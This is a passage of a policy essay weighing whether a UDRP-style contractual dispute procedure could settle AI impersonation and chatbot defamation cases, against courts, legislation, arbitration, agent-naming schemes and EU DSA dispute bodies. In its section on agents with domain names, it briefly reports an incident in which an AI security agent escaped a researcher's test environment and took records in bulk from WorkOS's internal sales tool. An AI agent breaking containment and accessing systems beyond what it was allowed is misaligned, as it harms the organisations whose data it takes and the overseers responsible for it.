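Many people who work with the UDRP think it is a success. In WIPO and ICA's *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025), 16 specialists described it as an "online dispute resolution best practice". (ICA is the Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain name investors.) Brand owners have recovered more than 100,000 names through WIPO alone, without paying for lawsuits in several countries at once. Registrars don't have to judge trademark complaints themselves. Nearly 100 country-code endings use the policy or a version of it. Beckham and Penna, in CGI.br's *15 years of SACI-Adm* (2025), treat the UDRP as the predecessor of Brazil's procedure. Hurter's *Who Could Have Imagined It Would Turn Out to Be This ‘Sublime’?* (2026) compares it with the procedure for South Africa's .za.

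WIPO has an interest in praising a procedure that it designed and charges for. ICA's endorsement is more persuasive because its members often have to defend their domain names against trademark owners. But both endorsed the procedure as a way to resolve clear cases of cybersquatting. They limited their review to trademarks and left other identifiers for separate discussion, so anyone who cites them in favor of an AI procedure is extending their argument.

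The extension might work like this. AI companies and platforms would all put the same clause in their terms, and users would agree to answer a complaint from anyone they were accused of imitating. The French teacher would have to prove three things, modelled on the UDRP's test:

1. the video imitates a recognizable real person;
2. the user had neither consent nor a legitimate reason, such as parody or news reporting; and
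3. the user made or posted the video in bad faith.

If the panel agreed, the platform would remove the video, and the AI company would close the account the user had made it with. The teacher wouldn't need a Brazilian court to do anything. This is the procedure's main attraction for people who can't realistically sue abroad. They would give up the chance of damages, but most of them have little chance of getting any.

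A rule this narrow would protect honest users, much as WIPO's decision to cover only deliberate abuse protected honest domain holders. It would also exclude most misattribution, because when a chatbot invents an accusation, there is usually nobody a panel could find to have acted in bad faith. In those cases, a panel would have to decide whether the statement was false and whether the AI company had corrected it. The company would then be the respondent in a procedure it had imposed through its own terms, whereas a registrar is never the respondent in a UDRP case.

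#### The username proposal

The most similar published proposal, Levy's *Socialsquatting*, concerns social media usernames. Levy writes for FairWinds Partners, a firm that helps brand owners deal with online abuse, including accounts that impersonate a company's chief executive. He complains that every platform has its own standards and that an in-house team can reject a report without explaining why. A company whose chief executive is impersonated on four platforms has to file four reports, with no assurance that any will succeed.

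Levy proposes a Social Uniform Dispute Resolution Policy, or SUDRP. Complainants would file in one place under one set of standards, and could get abusive usernames taken down on several platforms with a single decision. Like the UDRP, it would allow fair use as a defense and let people take part without a lawyer. Platforms might like it because having someone else decide could reduce their liability. Levy wasn't writing about AI, but a fake account posing as an executive does much the same harm whether a person or an AI agent runs it.

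The idea dates back to at least 2009, when Widmer raised uniform dispute resolution for social networks in *Where is Social Networking Going?*, at a WIPO conference on the UDRP's tenth anniversary. FairWinds Partners' *Socially Unacceptable?* describes a 2011 presentation of the SUDRP, given jointly with Kristine Dorrain of the National Arbitration Forum, a dispute provider now called Forum. Levy's article is undated, but it refers to Twitter as X, a name adopted in 2023, so he was still trying to interest people in the idea at least 12 years after that presentation.

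Levy says that no organisation has the authority over social media that ICANN has over domain names, and that each platform would probably insist its own policy was better. Defending a username would also have to be affordable and easy to understand, or complainants would abuse the system. He suggests that an existing dispute provider could draft a policy and take it to the large platforms, perhaps with some encouragement from legislators.

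#### Copyright and online shopping

Others have tried to extend the procedure. Sachdev's *Towards an improved UDRP and platform policies* covers online marketplaces, search advertising, social media, apps and the metaverse, and the related book *Digital Trademarks and Brands* recommends a similar uniform process for trademark complaints on platforms. In 2017 the Domain Name Association, an industry group, proposed a voluntary procedure for clear cases of copyright abuse, so that registrars and registries would not have to act as judges. CircleID (2017) reported that the proposal was controversial.

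In *Implementing an Online Dispute Resolution Scheme*, Bowers (2011) made the most far-reaching proposal: ICANN's contracts should require every business with a domain name to give its customers a fair way to resolve disputes online. A customer could start a proceeding against a business that refused, and the business could lose its domain name. Bowers described an American who ordered glasses online and received a pair with badly ground lenses. The seller offered a 30 percent refund if the customer paid to ship them back, and had no assets in the United States that the customer could pursue.

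AI companies need domain names too, so the same threat could in principle make them accept an AI procedure. Bowers didn't propose this, and it would be a drastic penalty for, say, refusing to hear a complaint about one video. Under his plan, as under any copy of the UDRP, a court may also be reluctant to enforce a contract of adhesion, meaning one that customers can't negotiate. Bowers's answer was to give customers an informed choice. He was thinking of shoppers, but for an AI company's users that might mean a choice of dispute providers.

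### Keeping the contracts and changing the decision-makers

According to WIPO and ICA, the UDRP's critics include many good-faith domain holders, and most criticism concerns particular cases or features of the procedure rather than having one at all. People with this view might accept a contract-based procedure for AI if someone redesigned it first.

Critics' best-known objection is that complainants choose where to file, so a dispute provider with a reputation for ruling against them could lose business to its rivals. Critics have also argued since the policy's early years that complainants misuse it against people with a fair or noncommercial use for a name. An AI procedure would raise this second concern more often because parody and political satire routinely imitate real people.

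WIPO and ICA list subjects for possible reform, including how providers appoint panelists, who should pay the costs, and whether to add an appeal. Changes in each area would have advantages and complications in a procedure for AI disputes.

The appointment problem is the easiest to fix. An independent office could assign each complaint to a dispute provider at random, and the provider could choose the panelist at random too. Neither the provider nor the panelist would then gain cases by pleasing one side. Random assignment would lose some expertise, because an expert in voice cloning might get a case about a fake account.

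Deciding who should pay is harder. A trademark owner can treat the filing fee as a business expense, but a teacher may not have the money. Making the loser pay would be unfair in practice, because a swindler who ignored the complaint would also ignore the bill, while a teacher who lost would probably pay it. AI companies and platforms could instead pay into a common fund, in proportion to their size. The dispute providers would then depend on the companies for their income, so this would be safe only if the companies had no say in which provider received the cases.

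WIPO considered including an appeal when it designed the UDRP but decided against it, leaving dissatisfied parties to go to court, which suits a company better than a satirist. ICANN's draft arbitration for intergovernmental organisations shows that a second private hearing is at least conceivable, but that hearing would add weeks, and somebody would have to decide whether the video stayed up in the meantime.

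WIPO and ICA oppose rewriting the UDRP from scratch, arguing that people rely on 25 years of decisions and that large changes would make results less predictable. This argument is sensible for domain names but has little force for AI, where there are no decisions to unsettle yet. Their account of ICANN's reviews is more useful here. The first phase, which mostly covered other trademark procedures, took more than four years. Five years later, ICANN had not fully carried out the resulting modest recommendations or begun to review the UDRP itself. If reform is this slow, the designers of an AI procedure should settle appointments, costs and appeals before the first case.

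#### Who would write the rules

WIPO and ICA's team had 16 members. Seven took part as panelists and four as lawyers for parties, while only one represented domain holders and one represented brand owners. The team also consulted 28 other experts, including noncommercial users and academics. Still, someone who lost a domain name under the UDRP might wonder why so many of its reviewers decide or argue UDRP cases for a living.

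People have also debated the broader question of whether AI governance should learn from ICANN. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named ICANN as one potential model in a *Washington Post* op-ed (covered for *Fortune* in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*). Early in 2026 Chris McElroy, a marketing consultant, published a list of questions about the comparison in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* on CircleID. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher with long experience of ICANN, answered him in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* on the same site.

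Mok thinks ICANN is the wrong model. It began when the United States wanted to hand over the running of the domain name system and the internet's pioneers were available to help design a replacement. Every domain name has to be unique, so companies can charge for each one, which gives ICANN a steady income. People also wanted a single internet, whereas Mok doubts that any sane person wants a single AI. He would still adopt ICANN's habit of making decisions from the bottom up and sharing power beyond large companies and governments.

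He was writing about governance as a whole and doesn't discuss the UDRP. If his lesson were applied to an AI procedure, users, satirists and the people most likely to become victims would help write the rules. AI companies would then put those rules into their terms instead of drafting their own.

Sophia Bekele, whose organisation fought ICANN over the .africa domain, replied in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that people who win complaints against ICANN often get no meaningful remedy. She thought Mok was presenting ICANN as a model, but he objected in a comment that he had argued the opposite. Bekele then quoted a 2024 LinkedIn post in which he seemed to call ICANN a "potential model". Those were Altman's words from the op-ed, so Mok may only have been sharing them. Bekele and Mok still agree that AI governance should not copy ICANN and that a wider group of people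 should help make AI's rules.

Pisanty (2026) praised Mok's article in a mailing-list post, *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, but pointed out that AI has no central point of control, at least so far. This is as much a problem for a redesigned UDRP as for a faithful copy.

### Leaving the disputes to legislatures, regulators and courts

A registrar can return a stolen domain name more or less as it was, but nobody can do the same for a person's reputation after thousands of people have watched a fake video. People who want public institutions to handle these disputes therefore put more weight on damages, which a UDRP panel can't award. They would also rather have a court interpret the law in a public ruling that other courts have to follow or at least answer. UDRP decisions are public too, but no court has to follow them. If the law gets the balance between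 dignity and satire wrong, voters can elect people to change it.

Trademark owners know the UDRP well, so their position is informative. In February 2025 the International Trademark Association (INTA) adopted a resolution on AI imitations of people, *Legislation On Deep Fakes (Digital Replicas)* (2025). INTA asked for legislation, including protection for people who have never made money from their likeness, and for a system in which platforms remove unauthorized replicas after a notice. The person who posted the material would be notified of the request and have a reasonable chance to contest it. INTA didn't ask for panels, which decide disputes under the UDRP.

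INTA noted that victims may lack the money to sue and that damages may not repair the harm. These reasons would also support something like the UDRP. But Congress already had a takedown bill before it, the NO FAKES bill, and platforms already knew takedown from copyright, so an association that wanted quick results had good reason to support that system.

Goodyear (2026) would rely on the right of publicity, the American right to control the use of one's identity. Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from most liability for what their users post but makes an exception for intellectual property. If the right of publicity counts as intellectual property, victims could sue the platform. A platform that faced lawsuits would have a reason to handle complaints properly, even if no contract required it to. Federal courts disagree about whether the exception covers this right, so for now a victim's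 chances depend partly on where in the United States the case is heard.

Foreign defendants are also a problem for this approach. In *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, Dinwoodie (2026) counts cybersquatting, the problem the UDRP addresses, as a case in which rules not tied to any one country's territory worked. But countries already broadly agreed about trademarks. They have no basic international norms on protecting a person's image, and no shared starting point for writing them. This also counts against a worldwide contractual rule on AI impersonation, because panels would have no common body of law to draw on.

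Dinwoodie also warns that an American statute may not reach a person abroad. In 2023 the Supreme Court limited the main US trademark law to cases involving relevant conduct in the United States. If courts read the NO FAKES bill the same way, he writes, it could be "quite toothless". The user in Brazil could upload the teacher's video from home and argue that everything he did took place there. Dinwoodie proposes that Congress write the law to plainly cover some foreign conduct.

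#### When a government brings the case

A regulator or city can sometimes do what a victim can't. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, describes a New Jersey teenager whose classmate used a website called Clothoff to turn her Instagram photos into fake nudes. Prosecutors did not bring charges, partly because witnesses refused to cooperate. She sued the classmate in February 2024, asking for $150,000 per image. In October 2025 she also sued the company she alleges runs the site. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and according to her complaint the people behind it are in Belarus.

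The City Attorney of San Francisco sued 16 such websites, including Clothoff, in August 2024. People had visited them more than 200 million times in the first half of that year. Most of the sites later became inaccessible, and the operators of two agreed in settlements to shut them down permanently. Louk works for the City Attorney's office, which may explain why he recommends government enforcement to support victims' own lawsuits. But the teenager probably could not have closed most of those sites herself. A contract-based procedure wouldn't have closed them either, because the operator of a site built to undress people is unlikely to adopt terms that protect those people.

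#### Tran's compensation system

Government lawsuits mostly stop harmful conduct, but victims may still go uncompensated. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks at how countries have compensated people for other cross-border risks. One of her examples of an AI harm is ChatGPT falsely implicating an Australian mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor considered suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's American developer, but the claim never went ahead. It would have raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law applied.

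Tran finds four useful features in existing systems:

- Strict liability makes a company responsible without proof that it was careless. The victim of an opaque AI system would otherwise have to show what its developer did wrong.
- Channelling sends every claim to one responsible party. Under the international nuclear conventions, that is the operator of the reactor, even if somebody else contributed to the accident.
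- A collective fund can pay victims when it is hard to say who caused the harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF ran no-fault programs for vaccine injuries, which covered people in countries without strong courts or insurers.
- Risk-sharing spreads very large losses. The Paris Convention on nuclear accidents requires at least €700 million of private insurance, followed by at least €500 million of national cover and €300 million from its member states together.

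Tran has serious doubts about transferring these to AI. Nuclear operators are large companies, while the business that adapts and sells an AI model may be a small startup that can't absorb the cost. Public money could cover the losses of companies that keep their profits. Rivalry between the United States and China makes a treaty unlikely. She therefore doesn't propose a particular institution, and her article is better read as design principles than as a plan.

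Compensation would also solve a different part of the mayor's problem. A fund could pay him, but it couldn't stop the chatbot from repeating the accusation, which he might well care about more. By Tran's own classification, harms with an identifiable victim and a short time span are the simplest kind and the best suited to private insurance. Insurers have begun to test policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. With insurance, someone still has to decide whether the chatbot made the statement, whether it was false and how much harm it did. A panel like the UDRP's could make these decisions for a compensation fund, so the two ideas could work together.

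### How ordinary AI arbitration differs

Companies can already take AI disputes to WIPO for mediation or arbitration, and WIPO recommends clauses they can put in their contracts. In one of its examples, an American healthcare company and a European supplier of AI medical technology had such a clause in their contract and settled a dispute over unpaid bills in just over a month. In another, a music technology company accused an online service of reverse-engineering its AI. WIPO invited both to mediate, and the service agreed to remove the infringing content within two weeks.

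JAMS, a large American arbitration company, introduced rules for AI disputes in June 2024. O'Neal and Artigliere explain in *Pioneering Dispute Resolution* that the rules apply only if the parties agree to use them, either in a contract or after a dispute has begun. An expert can inspect the AI system in a secure environment that the system's owner controls, which would be valuable in a case about what a model did and why. The parties have 75 days after a first conference to gather the facts, and the hearing starts within 60 days after that.

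The French teacher could propose arbitration to the user in Brazil, but a swindler has no reason to accept. In *Unlocking the multibillion dollar digital persona market*, Chan promotes a Hong Kong arbitration center as a better option than foreign lawsuits against anonymous or overseas infringers. The center's awards may well be enforceable in many countries, but an anonymous infringer would first have to agree to arbitrate. The center will be more useful to a singer who licensed her voice to a company that then broke the agreement.

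Confidentiality is another difficulty. The JAMS rules require the parties to keep the proceedings and the award private. Two companies with trade secrets will want that, but the mayor would want everyone to know that the accusation was false. The UDRP avoids the problems of consent and confidentiality because respondents agree to the process when they buy the domain name, and decisions are normally published online.

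### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Can anyone make AI companies and platforms take part? A copied or redesigned UDRP needs them to adopt the same terms and obey the panels. A government can use force of law, but mainly against companies within its reach.
2. Can a panel decide these cases from documents? Supporters of a copy would take only the obvious ones. Supporters of the courts expect arguments about consent, satire or the workings of a model that need witnesses and experts.
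3. Would the procedure be fast and cheap enough? The UDRP's two months are quick for a lawsuit and slow for a viral video, and an appeal would make them longer.
4. Would it favor complainants? If the UDRP's results are fair, there is little reason to redesign it. If they aren't, copying it would put satirists and other honest users at risk.
5. Who has the right to make the rules? Supporters of a copy can accept a private rule if it is narrow and leaves the courts open. Mok's argument points toward sharing the drafting with users and victims, while supporters of legislation want elected representatives to do it.

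## Whether AI companies and platforms can be made to take part

A registrar can carry out a UDRP decision without the losing cybersquatter's help, and the name won't work without a registrar. The registrar obeys because ICANN can withdraw its accreditation. Without accreditation it can't sell names under .com or any other generic ending, and ICANN can move its existing customers to a competitor. A sensible registrar wouldn't risk its accreditation to protect one customer who pays a small annual fee.

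An AI procedure would need companies in a similar position. They would have to be able to identify the respondent, at least as an account holder, and to carry out a decision without anyone else's help. Someone would also need the power to punish them for refusing.

### Possible control points for AI

| Company | Whom it can identify | What it can do | Who could punish a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
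| Registrar under the UDRP | The holder of the name, though the details may be false | Transfer or cancel the name | ICANN |
| Hosted AI service | The user, if someone can trace the output to the service | Close the account, filter the model's output | Courts and regulators |
| Platform | The account that posted | Remove the post, close or hand over the account | Courts and regulators |
| App store | The developer of an app | Remove the app | Courts and regulators |
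| Hosting company | The operator of a website | Take the website offline | Courts and regulators |
| Payment firm | The seller, and often the buyer | Stop payments to the seller | Courts and regulators |
| Registrar of an AI company's website | The holder of the name | Suspend the name | ICANN, if it wrote the duty into its contracts |

The last column is repetitive because AI has no equivalent of ICANN. A company doesn't need a private body's accreditation to sell a chatbot or a video generator, so no such body can stop it from selling one by withdrawing accreditation.

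Suppose the user in Brazil made the video of the French teacher with a hosted AI service, which runs the model on the company's own computers. The company can close his account and block further requests that use the teacher's face. It may also have a payment record and a log of his requests, which is more than many registrars know about a squatter. But the teacher has only the video, which usually won't reveal whose model made it. The teacher might have to ask several companies to search their logs, and would find it hard to disprove a company's denial.

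When a chatbot makes a false statement about someone, the AI company is usually the only party that could carry out a ruling, because nobody else can change what the model generates. But the company is also the accused, and would have to spend money changing its own product if it lost. A registrar that carries out a UDRP decision loses a customer at worst. An AI company therefore has more reason to resist a ruling than a registrar has, and would face weaker consequences for doing so.

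Platforms are a better place to start for videos and fake accounts. The teacher can see which platform is showing the video, and the platform can remove it without knowing which model made it. Governments have also begun to threaten platforms with penalties for refusing, as the United States has with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But each platform can act only on its own service, so if a video is on four platforms, all four must comply.

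An app store could play a role like ICANN's by requiring developers to accept a dispute procedure or be removed from the store. This threat would worry a small company whose customers all come through a phone app more than a large AI company that people can also reach through its website. Removing a popular app over one video would punish many users who had done nothing wrong, so the store would need a smaller penalty to make its threat believable.

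Hosting companies and payment firms can act against a website even when its owners live where no court will help the victim. That makes them useful against a site like Clothoff but poorly suited to a dispute about one video, because a payment firm can't remove the video and a hosting company may only be able to switch off the whole website. An operator who is cut off can also look for another host or take payment in cryptocurrency.

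A registrar could also suspend an AI company's own domain name, as Bowers proposed for online shops. But ICANN would first have to add a duty to do so to its contracts, and that duty would go well beyond deciding who should hold a name.

A workable procedure would probably need several companies to take part. The platform would remove the disputed video, the AI company would stop the user from making another, and an app store or a government would penalize either company if it refused. Most large competitors would also have to join, because any AI service outside the procedure could become the kind of haven that WIPO feared for cybersquatters.

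### Downloadable models and copies already in circulation

Some AI companies publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Anyone who downloads such an open-weight model can run it on their own computer. The company then has no account to close, no log to search and no way to recall the copy. Its license may forbid impersonation, but to enforce it the company would have to find the user and sue, and the teacher would again depend on the courts.

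A website that distributes AI models could remove one trained to imitate a particular singer. That would stop new downloads from that site, but copies people had already saved would still work. Domain names don't have this problem, because once a registrar has transferred a .com name, the former holder can't keep a copy that still receives mail sent to that name.

The same thing happens with the output. Viewers who have saved the teacher's video can post it on another platform or send it through private messages. Platforms can compare digital fingerprints to find other copies, as the NO FAKES bill would require some of them to do, but a user may be able to avoid a match by altering the video.

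Still, a fake usually has to reach an audience to damage somebody's reputation, and the large audiences are on large platforms. Open-weight models therefore weaken the case for using AI companies as control points much more than the case for using platforms. The exception is fraud aimed at one person. If a swindler clones a daughter's voice with a downloaded model and telephones her mother, there may be no post to remove and no AI company that knows about it.

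### An AI agent with a domain name

AI agents can make the respondent even harder to find. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes an intrusion on 30 October 2026 at WorkOS, a company that sells login software. An AI security agent had escaped from a researcher's test environment and taken records in bulk from an internal sales tool. WorkOS did not find the agent's owner. The researcher came forward after reading the company's first notice.

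Domain companies have proposed a way to show who answers for an agent. The Agent Name Service, which began at the registrar GoDaddy, would tie each agent to a domain name. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, give the example of a company that tells its payment agent to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. The payment agent has no good way to tell the supplier's agent from a fake one at a lookalike address. Under their draft, registration would work like this:

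1. The operator asks a registration authority to register the agent and proves that it controls the domain name.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties the domain to one version of the agent, under a name such as ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com. An ordinary website certificate secures the address itself.
3. The authority enters the registration in a public log. The log's design makes it possible to detect any later change or deletion.
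4. Another agent can check the certificate and the log before it sends any money.

If the operator changes the software, it has to register a new version.

The minimum registration requires control of a domain but no evidence of which company is behind it. A fraudster could therefore register an agent under a lookalike domain, and the payment agent could correctly confirm that it was dealing with the holder of that domain. Operators can add proof of their organization's identity, and a payment agent could require it. Without that requirement, the supplier would still need something like the UDRP to take the lookalike domain away.

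#### What a UDRP transfer would change

Suppose the fraudster who registered a lookalike of the French company's name now runs an invoicing agent from that domain, and the company wins a UDRP case. The agent could have kept sending invoices until the company won, because the lock on a disputed domain doesn't stop the domain from working.

After the transfer, the company decides where the name points, so customers' agents that look it up no longer reach the fraudster's server. But the fraudster's agent could still use its certificate for a while to identify itself when it contacts others.

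Courtney and colleagues would require the registration authority to revoke the old registration once it detects that control of the domain has changed. The authority could detect this when it repeats its check on the domain, which it does whenever the operator renews a certificate or registers a new version. A monitoring service also watches the registrar's records for a new holder, but this may fail because registrars now commonly withhold the holder's name. The authority would also notice if the French company registered its own agent at the same address, which may be the company's quickest way to get the old registration revoked. The draft's target is for the certificate to show as invalid within five minutes of revocation.

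The fraudster would keep the agent's code, model and server, any money it had collected, and the private keys, which the authority never holds. The fraudster could then buy another lookalike domain and register the same agent there. Courtney and colleagues describe a software kit that reduces registration to a single command, which makes it easier for fraudsters as well as honest developers. An operator can attach a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for organizations, so that its reputation follows it from one domain to the next. But the identifier is optional, and a fraudster would leave it out.

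The French company would receive the name along with its history. The log entries are permanent, and services that score agents could attach an agent's reputation to its domain. The revocation would also be in the log, so a service that checked the log could tell the two holders apart.

A transfer would be a poor remedy if the fraudster rented space for the agent on somebody else's domain. Taking away supplier.example.com would mean taking example.com from the hosting company, along with the addresses of all its other customers, and a panel would have little reason to find that the hosting company had acted in bad faith. Such arrangements could be common, since many agents would have to share a domain if their number grows as forecast. Bladel (2026), in *ANS*, GoDaddy slides for a meeting of companies with ICANN contracts, estimates more than a billion agents by 2030, compared with about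 350 million registered domain names today.

#### Who would enforce the names

The original plan for governing the Agent Name Service was more ambitious. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025) proposed that operators register parts of an agent's name with an authority similar to ICANN. The newer draft uses ordinary domain names, so ICANN's existing rules apply. Bladel presents this as an advantage, but those rules decide who should hold the domain and don't provide a way to complain about what an agent does there. Courtney and colleagues leave "dispute arbitration" to a future paper on governance.

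The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, took on the Agent Name Service in November 2026 with support from eleven organizations. Rudra (2026), in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, reports that people from GoDaddy hold three of the five seats on its steering committee. After the first election, due within 12 months, no company may hold half or more of the seats. This limit is worth having because GoDaddy sells domain names and would presumably sell more if every agent needed one.

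When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans in June, it said that users would be able to verify an agent's permissions. According to Rudra, the service covers only the agent's identity. The system that receives a request has to add the identity check and decide what the agent may do.

None of this is compulsory. The draft by Courtney and colleagues has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it has competitors, including DNSid, from the domain company Identity Digital. *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*, in the German newsletter Domain Brief, reported in September that the IETF had held a special session in July on finding AI agents but had not yet formed a working group.

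The service probably wouldn't have stopped the intrusion at WorkOS, because an agent that has escaped from a test doesn't need to present a certificate. Registrars obey ICANN because they can't do business without it, but an agent can currently operate without a registered name. Losing a name would become a serious penalty only if banks, shops and platforms refused to deal with unregistered agents.

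### The EU's dispute bodies

The EU already requires platforms to take part in outside dispute settlement, but the decisions do not bind them. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, users can challenge a platform's moderation decision before an independent body. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. National regulators certify each body for up to five years, after checking its expertise and independence from the platforms. They can revoke the certificate if the body no longer qualifies.

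If a platform refused to remove the fake video, the French teacher could choose any body that handled that type of complaint against that platform in a suitable language. The service is usually free or cheap for the user, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. The platform has to engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. The teacher can still go to court.

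The most detailed figures come from Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit in Dublin that reviews decisions by Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its own moderation. According to its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025), Appeals Centre Europe charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides and users nothing.

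Appeals Centre Europe hoped to start accepting complaints about impersonation in 2026, but they were still outside its scope according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026). Its results can therefore only suggest how platforms would treat an AI procedure. The French teacher might get around the exclusion by reporting the video as a scam, since it promotes a fraudulent investment. The centre began accepting disputes about scams in December 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had reviewed 45 disputes over content that platforms had left online, and it disagreed with the platform in 80% of them.

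One Appeals Centre Europe case comes close to AI impersonation. In March 2026 International Media Support, a non-profit, complained about a TikTok video in which a newsreader appeared to report on Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Whoever posted it had added an artificial voice and used AI to match the newsreader's lips to the words. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's own rules on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April.

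#### Winning by default

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. About four-fifths of the eligible ones concerned Facebook or Instagram. By the end of March it had made these decisions:

| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 11.6% |
| Disagreed with the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 16.7% |
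| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 71.7% |

In a default decision, Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user without seeing the content because the platform didn't supply it within 30 days. Users won 88% of the time if default decisions are counted as wins, and 59% of the time (1,714 out of 2,907) if they are excluded.

The 59% figure better measures how often Appeals Centre Europe thought the platform was wrong, but it doesn't represent moderation decisions in general. Slightly more than half of the reviewed decisions concerned hate speech, and three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. In disputes about misinformation that platforms had left online, which may be more like many deepfake cases, the platform lost only 31% of the time.

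The process worked worst for account suspensions. Users sent more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were eligible. Appeals Centre Europe could examine the content in fewer than 150 of the eligible requests (under 3%), and it sided with the user in about a third of the cases it examined. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts.

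Appeals Centre Europe decides more disputes by default when the platform holds the evidence. When a post is still online, the Centre can open the link the user provides, and only about a third of its decisions were defaults. The share was about two-thirds when the platform had removed the post, and nearly all for suspended accounts. Anyone designing a procedure for AI disputes should expect the same pattern. A panel can watch the teacher's video for itself, but it would need the AI company's logs to find out who made it.

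Under the UDRP, the complainant still has to prove the case when the respondent says nothing, but a decision in the complainant's favor leads to a transfer of the domain name. In the EU, the user wins automatically if the platform doesn't respond, but may get nothing. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users who won but are frustrated with the result.

#### Whether platforms obey

Appeals Centre Europe can't give an overall compliance rate because platforms don't consistently tell it what they have done. It reports that it sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. TikTok and Meta have each carried out some of its other decisions. TikTok told the centre that it had restored a Romanian user's post and removed the strike against the account, and Meta put back a Czech photographer's picture.

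User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has better figures. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and three colleagues, compares them with those of other bodies. Two of the five work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both employers would benefit if platforms took the system more seriously.

User Rights found that the final status of the content matched its decision in 64.9% of cases overall, but in nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. These rates somewhat overstate compliance because they include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change. A stricter measure is how often complainants got what they asked for, which was in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

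These companies were all subject to the same law, so the gap must come largely from how each company chose to respond or how well its systems coped. A duty to take part in good faith hasn't been enough to produce consistent results. Registrars have much less choice because ICANN doesn't let them treat a panel's decision as advice, though some are slow to transfer names.

The system does get some results without binding decisions. User Rights begins by sending the platform the user's explanation and asking it to reconsider, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended at that stage because the platform reversed its decision. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Platforms' own appeals systems, which the DSA also requires, handle far more cases. Users have challenged 165 million decisions through them, and platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's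 *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Many victims of AI impersonation may therefore do better with a good internal complaints process than with any outside panel.

Hughes, who runs Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026) that the decisions matter even when platforms ignore them. He points out that large numbers of decisions reveal patterns in a platform's mistakes, and that the DSA lists carrying out such decisions as one way for large platforms to reduce the risks they create. A regulator can therefore ask a platform why it refuses to carry out so many. This is a reasonable argument about moderation as a whole, but it offers less to one teacher whose video is still online.

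#### The platforms' reply

Platforms dispute some of this, and their explanations are reported mainly by the bodies that complain about them. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the content, even though the user has supplied all the details both sides agreed were necessary. Some argue that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. YouTube maintains that the DSA doesn't cover comments. Appeals Centre Europe rejects the argument about suspensions and is concerned about YouTube's position.

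The technical explanation is at least partly believable. Eder and colleagues note that some platforms have trouble tracing a moderation decision through their own systems because the records are kept in separate places. The Austrian dispute body reported that a complicated process for connecting with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. Appeals Centre Europe also asks for the last post that led to a suspension, but a platform may have suspended the account for reasons other than a single post.

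But some of these problems became easier to solve once a platform decided to cooperate. YouTube supplied no content in the first reporting period, and Appeals Centre Europe could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube later finalized a data-sharing agreement and began sending content. Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are now discussing common standards that may help with suspensions.

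### What would settle the question

The EU's results don't show how a platform would behave if it had promised to carry out decisions, because Article 21 doesn't require that promise. Several large AI companies and platforms would have to make it, because if only one did, the people most likely to cause trouble could move to its competitors. The companies could put the same binding clause in their terms, agree to carry out decisions within a fixed number of days, and let an outside body penalize them if they didn't.

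How companies acted after signing would matter more than how many signed. The most informative cases would be those a company lost and disagreed with, especially when the decision required it to change its own model. An outside body would need to publish how many of these decisions each company carried out, how long it took, and how often the panel had to decide without evidence that only the company had. A result close to TikTok's 90% would be encouraging, provided it didn't depend on counting cases the company had won.

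Someone would also have to impose the penalty. If a large AI company refused to comply with a decision and an app store or regulator did nothing, other companies would learn that they could break their promise to comply too.

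## Whether AI harms can be decided on written evidence

A binding promise from platforms and AI companies would do little good if panels often got the facts wrong. UDRP panels decide cases from documents. Each side normally gets one submission, and neither can make the other hand over its files. The complainant has to show that its claims are more likely true than not.

WIPO describes these practices in its Overview 3.1, a February 2026 guide to how panels usually rule. Panelists don't have to follow the guide, but WIPO reviewed thousands of decisions to write it and reports that most rulings fit its summaries.

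### Why documents usually suffice for domain names

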